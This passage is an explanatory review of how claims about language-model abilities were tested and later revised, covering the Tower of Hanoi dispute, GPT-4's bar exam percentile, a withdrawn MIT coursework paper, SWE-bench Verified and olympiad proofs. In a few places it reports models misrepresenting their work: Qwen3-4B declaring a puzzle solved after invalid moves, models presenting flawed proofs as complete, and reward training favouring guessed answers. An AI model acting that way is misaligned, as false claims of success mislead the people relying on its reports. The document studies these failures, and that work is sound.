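Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the opposite mistake of dismissing a working method because people do the task differently. If a network adds numbers by an unfamiliar algorithm that works on every sum, it can add. A table of memorised sums would not count, because it fails on new ones. Millière and Rathkopf therefore judge competence by how widely a method works. The tests of Wu and Ullman are compatible with this standard, because they look for conditions under which a method stops working.

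Researchers studying analogy puzzles have interpreted the same failure differently. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as working out that if ABC changes to ABE, MNO should change to MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, so that the solver had to look up which letter came next. Models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which models did badly without tools.

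Neither reading follows from the score alone. An experimenter could ask the models to find the letter two places after O in the shuffled alphabet, with no analogy involved. If they fail, the original test measured counting as well as analogy. If they succeed and still fail the full puzzle, Lewis and Mitchell's reading becomes more plausible. The experimenter could also check whether counting causes the failures by giving the models a program that counts and leaving the analogy to them.

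### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking". They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary, and concluded that the models' accuracy collapses beyond a certain complexity.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then

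T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, so T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution without changing the method. At about ten tokens per move, the lists also soon become too long to write:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million |

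On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on was nearly perfect with five disks, but reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. Near that point, they also wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help. On River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people with limits on who may be left together, Claude failed with three pairs, which requires only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

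*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Lawsen credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus, makes three main objections. The long lists exceeded what the models could output, and some models stopped early and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. The models also got no credit on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve. Finally, when Lawsen asked for a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

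The objection about River Crossing was right, and in their revised version Shojaee and colleagues limited that puzzle to fewer than six pairs and dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But output limits can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens of a 64,000-token allowance. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes before models reach the limit and suggests that they cut their answers short. That explanation doesn't fit the error analysis well, because the first mistake with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255.

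The program test is inconclusive too. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks and tutorials, so a model could write one from memory. Lawsen also ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. But his test does show that a model can produce the method and still fail to write out every move.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time from the current position, so that no answer had to be long. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule or finishing. On River Crossing, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five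 pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work.

Neither length alone nor a complete inability to plan therefore explains failure. The Hanoi result is harder to interpret because dividing the puzzle into parts makes the task harder in another way. A player who starts in the middle has to work out from the position which stage of the solution comes next, while a player who has made every move so far can just continue.

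### One failure, two explanations

A model that fails at eight disks may not understand the solution, or it may understand it and make occasional slips. Since the models also failed when they had the algorithm, finding a strategy can't have been the only obstacle. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that small errors in the attention mechanism build up over a long repetitive task until one of them changes a token. They predict accuracy a from the length of the task c:

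a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete form. When q = 2, this simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at length 100, 22 per cent at 200 and 6 per cent at 400. A graph of these numbers looks like a collapse, although the method and the noise rate never change.

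They tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, such as reversing a list, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted well in most cases, better than the formula that assumes independent errors, but failed completely in one. They fitted r and q separately for each task and model, which makes a good fit easier to get. The formula doesn't explain why models wrote shorter chains of thought on the hardest puzzles.

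A model that doesn't understand the solution should often choose the wrong next move, even when it has the rules, the strategy and the current position, while one that only slips occasionally should get nearly every individual move right. *LEAD* (2026) describes a design that can distinguish these two explanations. The model receives the best strategy and has to state both its move and the resulting position, so researchers can see whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

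*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) provides strong evidence that occasional slips can explain a model's failures on long puzzles. Its system, MAKER, divides the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single moves and takes a vote among several answers for each one. It solved the 20-disk version, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Voting corrects occasional errors, but it would not have worked if the model had usually preferred the wrong move. The result doesn't show that an unaided model can complete long tasks, since a single response would have failed.

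Smaller models can fail while claiming success. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes Qwen3-4B's attempt at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks. The model made 22 correct moves, then put a large disk on a small one. It kept making invalid moves and announced at move 63 that all the disks had reached the final peg. Seven disks require at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six. Someone who read only the last line would have thought the model had succeeded.

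Newer models still have this problem. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on circuit problems of adjustable depth. Without tools, Sol solved 10 out of 10 problems at depth 15 and Opus solved 6. At depth 127, each solved 3 out of 100. At depth 255, Sol solved 1 and Opus solved none. Every long request ran to completion, so cut-off answers don't explain the failures. When Sol could run code, it solved 88 per cent of the deepest problems, with four server failures counted as wrong answers.

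The rate of decline varies greatly between models. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests whether models can link items through a chain of equivalences, such as linking A to C when A is equivalent to B and B to C. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed as soon as the answer needed more than one link. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an error rate of only 0.04 per cent at three links and 0.78 per cent at seven. That is still about a doubling with each added link, so it is unsafe to assume that its accuracy holds for much longer chains.

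The 2025 experiments therefore found a real weakness in carrying out long, exact procedures without tools, which some strong 2026 models still have. The experiments gave much less support to the broader claim that the models' reasoning is an illusion. Shojaee and colleagues defend leaving tools out by comparing the puzzles to a mathematics exam in which the teacher wants to see the student's own working. This defense is reasonable for a claim about the model alone, but not for one about a deployed system that can run code.

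### Controls for claims of ability and inability

To claim that a model has an ability, an evaluator needs questions that the model can't have seen, preferably written after its training ended. Some should change a rule or detail in a familiar problem so that the answer changes, and the evaluator should check separately that the model noticed the change. The questions should also require the model to use each concept in several ways, because a model that defines a concept correctly may still give wrong examples of it. The model has to score higher than it could by guessing in the test's format, and someone has to check the whole answer, not just its conclusion.

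A claim that a model cannot do a task requires different checks. The evaluator should confirm that every puzzle has a solution and that the answer fits within the output limit. Separate tests of component skills, such as counting, reading the format or making a single move, show whether the model failed because it lacks one of them. The evaluator should also try several prompts and give the model enough tokens to reason and, if the claim covers deployed systems, the tools that users would have. If the claim compares models with people, people should take the same test with the same instructions and practice.

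Showing that a model can or cannot do a task takes enough trials. Shojaee and colleagues used 25 samples for each puzzle size. At 95 per cent confidence, a model that fails all 25 could still have a true success rate of up to 11 per cent, and one that fails all of 100 could have a rate of up to 3 per cent. A model that succeeds ten times out of ten could have a true rate as low as 74 per cent. An evaluator should report these limits along with the model's version, the prompt, the reasoning budget and the tools, because changing any of them can reverse the result.

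## Claims about ability that were later revised

Many well-known claims about language models were published without such controls. Some were later revised because their evidence was wrong, others because people had misread sound evidence or because later models could do what earlier ones could not. The six cases below include examples of each.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which people in many US states must pass to become lawyers. It put this score at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, and GPT-3.5's score of 213 at about the 10th. News outlets and legal scholars widely repeated the 90th-percentile figure.

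OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on the bar exam. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found no source for this figure in OpenAI's report, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles for it. The figure matches a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower, so the same score earns a higher percentile in February than in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

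Martínez compared GPT-4 with several groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

He had to estimate the last two rows. He assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean μ of 287.6, and worked out the standard deviation σ from the pass rate in New York. GPT-4's percentile is then

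Φ((298 − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from the mean. His results imply a σ of about 35, so GPT-4 scored about 0.3 standard deviations above the average first-timer.

About 31 per cent of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. Leaving them out puts GPT-4 at (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or the 45th percentile of those who passed. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th, but in his conversion table that corresponds to a score of 300. Comparing GPT-4 only with those who passed also means less than it seems to, because candidates gain little by scoring above the pass mark.

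GPT-4's score is more certain than its percentile, at least for the multiple-choice half. Martínez repeated that half 50 times, and GPT-4 got 75.6 per cent right, against 75.7 per cent in the original experiment. The essay scores are less certain because the lawyers who graded them did not report using the official marking scheme or being trained as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland, whose own scores are unknown. If they gave GPT-4 nine points too many, its essays would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers, though GPT-4 would still have passed the exam by 19 points.

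Better prompting could have raised the result. GPT-4 answered 70.9 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt only asked it to answer, and 79.5 per cent when the prompt included worked examples. Among people taking the exam for the first time, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles respectively for this half of the exam.

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam holds up, but the claim that it beat 90 per cent of candidates depended on an unusually weak comparison group. The improvement over GPT-3.5 was still large, from about the 2nd to the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) repeats the lower estimates, as other later work has, and adds that outsiders can't verify the claim that GPT-4's training data contained none of the exam questions.

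GPT-4 is now an old model, so its exact rank matters mainly as a warning about how to read newer models' percentiles. Even an accurate percentile would be limited evidence of legal skill. Practising lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions, and Martínez considers the essays, where GPT-4 ranked lowest, closer to their work.

### A perfect score on MIT coursework

In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 could correctly answer every question in a test set from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had collected 4,550 questions from 30 courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science, and drew the 288 test questions at random from those that had official solutions and did not involve images. The result spread quickly on social media as a claim that GPT-4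 had scored 100 per cent on the curriculum.

GPT-4 reached a perfect score over several rounds of attempts. After it answered a question, a second prompt gave it the official solution and had it grade the answer from 0 to 5. If the answer scored less than 5, the researchers tried the question again with another method. First they added the three most similar questions, with their solutions, to the prompt. Then they asked for a chain of thought, had the model criticise its own answer, and finally asked it to answer as various named experts.

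| Method added | Share graded correct | Questions left, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 29 |
| Similar questions with solutions | 93% | 20 |
| Chain of thought | 95% | 14 |
| Self-criticism | 97% | 9 |
| Named experts | 100% | 0 |

This procedure used the answer key to decide when to stop, so its high scores are like those of a student who can resubmit each answer until the teacher accepts it.

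Repeated attempts also magnify the effect of the grader's mistakes. If GPT-4 accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers, and its decisions on different answers are independent, a question that the model can't answer has a 67 per cent chance of being counted as solved within five attempts. A question isn't retried once an answer is accepted, so later attempts go to the questions on which a grading mistake is most likely to raise the score.

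Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, began to doubt the method within an hour of reading the paper. According to Wccftech, they found ten questions that nobody could solve from the information given, and that the similar questions in the prompt leaked solutions. Such leaks were likely because the researchers split the MIT questions, which had 2.7 parts on average, into separate items that each began with the shared introduction. The item most similar to part (b) could easily be part (a), and the solution to one part may give away the other.

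If ten of the 288 questions had no solution, a model could legitimately score at most 278, or 96.5 per cent. A perfect score therefore required either leaked answers or a grader that accepted wrong answers.

The students and some outside experts also regraded 96 of GPT-4's first attempts, which it had made without any similar questions in the prompt. They judged about 58 per cent correct, 32 per cent incorrect, and the rest invalid or mostly correct. Zhang and colleagues had reported 90 per cent correct. The regrading was unfinished, and a sample of this size has a margin of error of about 10 points, but even counting the rest as correct would bring the total to only 68 per cent. Leaked solutions can't explain this gap, so GPT-4 probably graded the answers very leniently.

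Three of the professors who co-wrote the paper issued a public statement about it on 24 June, and the paper was later withdrawn. Unlike the bar exam score, this result was wrong, because the test could not support it however it was interpreted. Answering more than half the questions on the first attempt would still have been a notable result in 2023.

AI has since come closer to what the paper claimed. A 2026 MIT report found that AI can credibly complete most undergraduate assignments, according to Entrepreneur UK's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments*. MIT's committee on AI lists problem sets and take-home exams among the parts of undergraduate education that AI is upending. Credibly completing most assignments is still much less than answering every question correctly, and later progress does not make the 2023 test valid.

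### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems reported in real open-source software. The model reads the report and the program, changes the code, and succeeds if the result passes automated tests. OpenAI introduced this version in 2024, after software developers screened the problems for fairness, and AI companies then used it as a leading measure of coding ability.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

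Tests that require details missing from the problem description lower scores, while contamination raises them. Suppose a user reports that a calendar program accepts 31 February. The developer who originally fixed the bug added an error called "BadDate", and the tests require that name, even though it isn't in the report. A model that fixes the bug but calls the error "InvalidDate" fails, while a model that was trained on the original fix may reproduce the name and pass. Contamination can therefore help a model most on problems where the tests reject correct fixes from other models.

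The flawed tests affected at least 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If they rejected every solution except the original one, a model that had memorised nothing could score no more than 83.6 per cent. The true limit is uncertain, because a flawed test may accept some correct solutions and the 362 problems outside the audit may also have faults. But the best score at the end of 2025, 80.9 per cent, was close to 83.6 per cent, so small differences between the leading models were weak evidence of which could program better. The 59.4 per cent cannot be generalised to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail.

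A company that presented its score as the share of new software problems its model could fix overstated the model's ability, because some of the problems weren't new to it. Assuming that the model couldn't fix the remaining 19 per cent put its ability too low. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Models may still be very good at repairing software, but measuring how good requires newer problems and better tests.

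### GPT-3 and everyday reasoning

In August 2020, Marcus and Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that GPT-3 wrote fluently but had almost no grasp of what it was writing about. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Another prompt described a lawyer whose suit trousers were stained, and in GPT-3's continuation the lawyer decided to wear a bathing suit to court.

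They attributed these failures to GPT-3's training, from which, in their view, it had learned correlations between words "and nothing more". They also noted that GPT-2 had shown the same weaknesses, and that training on a hundred times more data had helped only a little.

Marcus and Davis published the results of all 157 tests, which they counted as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these numbers "essentially meaningless", for good reason. They had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and left out the ones the game handled sensibly, without recording how many.

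This kind of selection can greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a model always answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and gets each of the other ten right half the time, for an average of 95 per cent. Dropping every question it answers correctly on a first run leaves about five of those ten, and the model will get only about half of them right on a second run.

The full list also shows that some of the failures in the essay depended on how Summers-Stay sampled the text. He ran most prompts twice, once taking the most probable continuation and once with some randomness. In the essay's example about getting a table through a doorway, GPT-3 wrote that you would saw the door in half. On the other run, it wrote that you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. The prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette also succeeded on one run, but the grape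 juice prompt failed on both.

Marcus and Davis expected critics to object that a different prompt would have worked. They showed that GPT-3 correctly called the grape juice mixture safe when the prompt was a two-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. This was a strong reason not to rely on GPT-3, but it did not show that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. The correct answer was also weak evidence that it had that knowledge, since a guess would have been right half the time.

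GPT-3 was a base model like GPT-2, and this prompt too reads like the start of a story. A narrator who mentions that the drinker can't smell anything is probably hinting that something is wrong with the drink. Marcus and Davis suggested that "You are now dead" often follows sentences like these. They took this as a sign that GPT-3 was not reasoning about juice, but a model that had learned about juice might have continued the story the same way.

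Later models did much better on tests of everyday reasoning. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model scored 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag, a test about everyday activities, so much of the improvement must have come from pretraining. Post-training then taught models to treat prompts as requests for help, which made the exact wording less important.

Giving the 157 prompts to a model from 2026 would prove little, because they have been online since 2020 with comments that explain the right answers. The tests showed that GPT-3 was unreliable but could not show how often it failed, and the essay's general claim about what such training can teach went much further than the test results. The warning against trusting a model because it writes well has held up better than that claim.

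### Planning

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could produce plans that work. Its senior researcher, Subbarao Kambhampati, became one of the best-known critics of claims that they could.

One of the tests was Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C is on top of A, B is on the table, and the goal is a stack with A on B and B on C. B has to go onto C before A goes onto B, so a correct plan puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. A program checks every move, so a plan that fails is marked wrong even if its explanation is well written.

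GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems and averaged about 12 per cent across the kinds of planning problem in the study. The researchers then disguised Blocksworld by replacing its terms with unrelated words, so that picking up a block might become "attack". GPT-4 solved almost none of the disguised problems, although the prompt still explained what each action did. Such changes do not affect a conventional planning program, which searches through possible sequences of moves.

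Kambhampati and his colleagues concluded that the models were recalling plans that roughly fitted the problem rather than working them out. They supported this by arguing that a model uses about the same computation for each token, however hard the problem, so it can't be carrying out a search that takes longer for harder problems.

The results improved in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the preview version solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. But it solved only about 24 per cent of the ordinary problems that needed at least 20 moves, and it identified only 27 per cent of the unsolvable problems as unsolvable.

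The argument about computation did not apply to o1 in the same way, because a reasoning model can write a longer chain of thought for a harder problem. OpenAI had also trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so predicting existing text was only part of its training.

Valmeekam and colleagues put o1 in a separate category, "large reasoning models". With that distinction, their findings about earlier models still stand. But many people use "language model" for both kinds, and anyone who cites the 2023 results as evidence about current chatbots is relying on tests of the wrong models.

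By late 2025 the gap had narrowed further. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-established conventional planner. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than it had for earlier models. Models probably still struggle with long plans, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made errors on deep circuit problems without tools in 2026. Kambhampati's advice to check a model's plans with a separate program is still sensible wherever a wrong plan would have serious consequences.

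### Proofs for mathematical olympiads

In March 2025, reasoning models were scoring well on competitions with numerical answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models could also write proofs. They gave several leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release, so the models could not have seen the solutions. Human experts marked each proof out of seven.

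Every model in the first version of the study scored below 5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers added soon afterwards, scored about 25 per cent. The models almost always presented their proofs as complete, even when an essential step was missing or false. Language models used as graders gave the proofs far higher marks than the human experts had, as GPT-4 probably did with the MIT coursework.

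One common error was to check a few small cases and assume that the pattern continued. For example, if you mark points around a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the lines divide the circle into at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for two, three, four and five points. Six points give at most 31 regions, not 32. Petrov and colleagues suspected that training was partly responsible. If a model is rewarded for the correct final answer, guessing from a pattern earns the reward whenever the pattern holds, whether or not the model proved it.

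Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both models had solved five of the six problems, writing their answers in ordinary mathematical prose. The competition's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while former medallists marked OpenAI's.

The public could not yet use either model. MathArena, the project behind *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the same six problems to publicly available models, and the best scored about 31 per cent, too low for a bronze medal. Someone who said in July 2025 that chatbots could not write olympiad proofs was therefore roughly right about publicly available ones, but wrong about what language models could do.

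Grok 4, which xAI released that month, also fell between the two extremes. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found it close to the best models on proof problems from difficult school competitions, but with much room for improvement. Epoch AI was paid for this evaluation but kept control of what it published.

By October 2026, the debate had moved from school competitions to research mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without such proofs could contain errors. *Proof or Bluff?* was right about the models it tested, but its low scores went out of date within months. Its finding that a confident proof may be false still applies to any result that nobody has checked.

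### Why the claims failed

The cases suggest five causes of error, and a claim can have more than one. The first is treating the pretraining objective as the whole of a model's training. People made this mistake when they argued that models trained by reinforcement learning can't plan because they are next-token predictors.

A second cause is treating one model, or one generation of models, as representative of the whole class. All three underclaims were wrong for this reason, as was the earlier prediction that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". Weak elicitation can lead to similar errors, since a model may fail because of the prompt or the sampling settings rather than a lack of ability. The GPT-3 tests are the clearest example.

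Flawed or contaminated tests can produce errors in either direction. They inflated the MIT result, while on SWE-bench Verified, models could pass from memory and correct work could fail. Flawed tests also explain why imitation models were overrated by crowd workers, who were impressed by their style, and perhaps the early theory-of-mind claims, which relied on a familiar type of story. The last cause is a wrong comparison group, which can make an accurate score look much better or worse than it is.

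These six chosen cases can't show whether overclaims or underclaims are more common. Each claim attracted enough attention that someone checked it or later results publicly contradicted it, and many claims never get that much attention.

| Claim | Direction of error | Original evidence | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 beat about 90 per cent of bar exam candidates | Overclaim | Score mostly sound, percentile misleading | Wrong comparison group |
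| GPT-4 could answer every MIT test question | Overclaim | Wrong | Flawed and contaminated test |
| SWE-bench Verified scores show how well models repair software | Mainly overclaim, but also understated ability | Unreliable and misread | Flawed and contaminated test |
| GPT-3's failures show that training on text teaches only correlations between words | Underclaim | Real failures, but selected; later overtaken | One model taken for the class; weak elicitation |
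| Language models can't plan | Underclaim | Sound for the models tested, then overtaken | Objective taken for the whole of training; one generation taken for the class |
| Language models can't write olympiad proofs | Underclaim | Sound for the models tested, then overtaken | One generation taken for the class |
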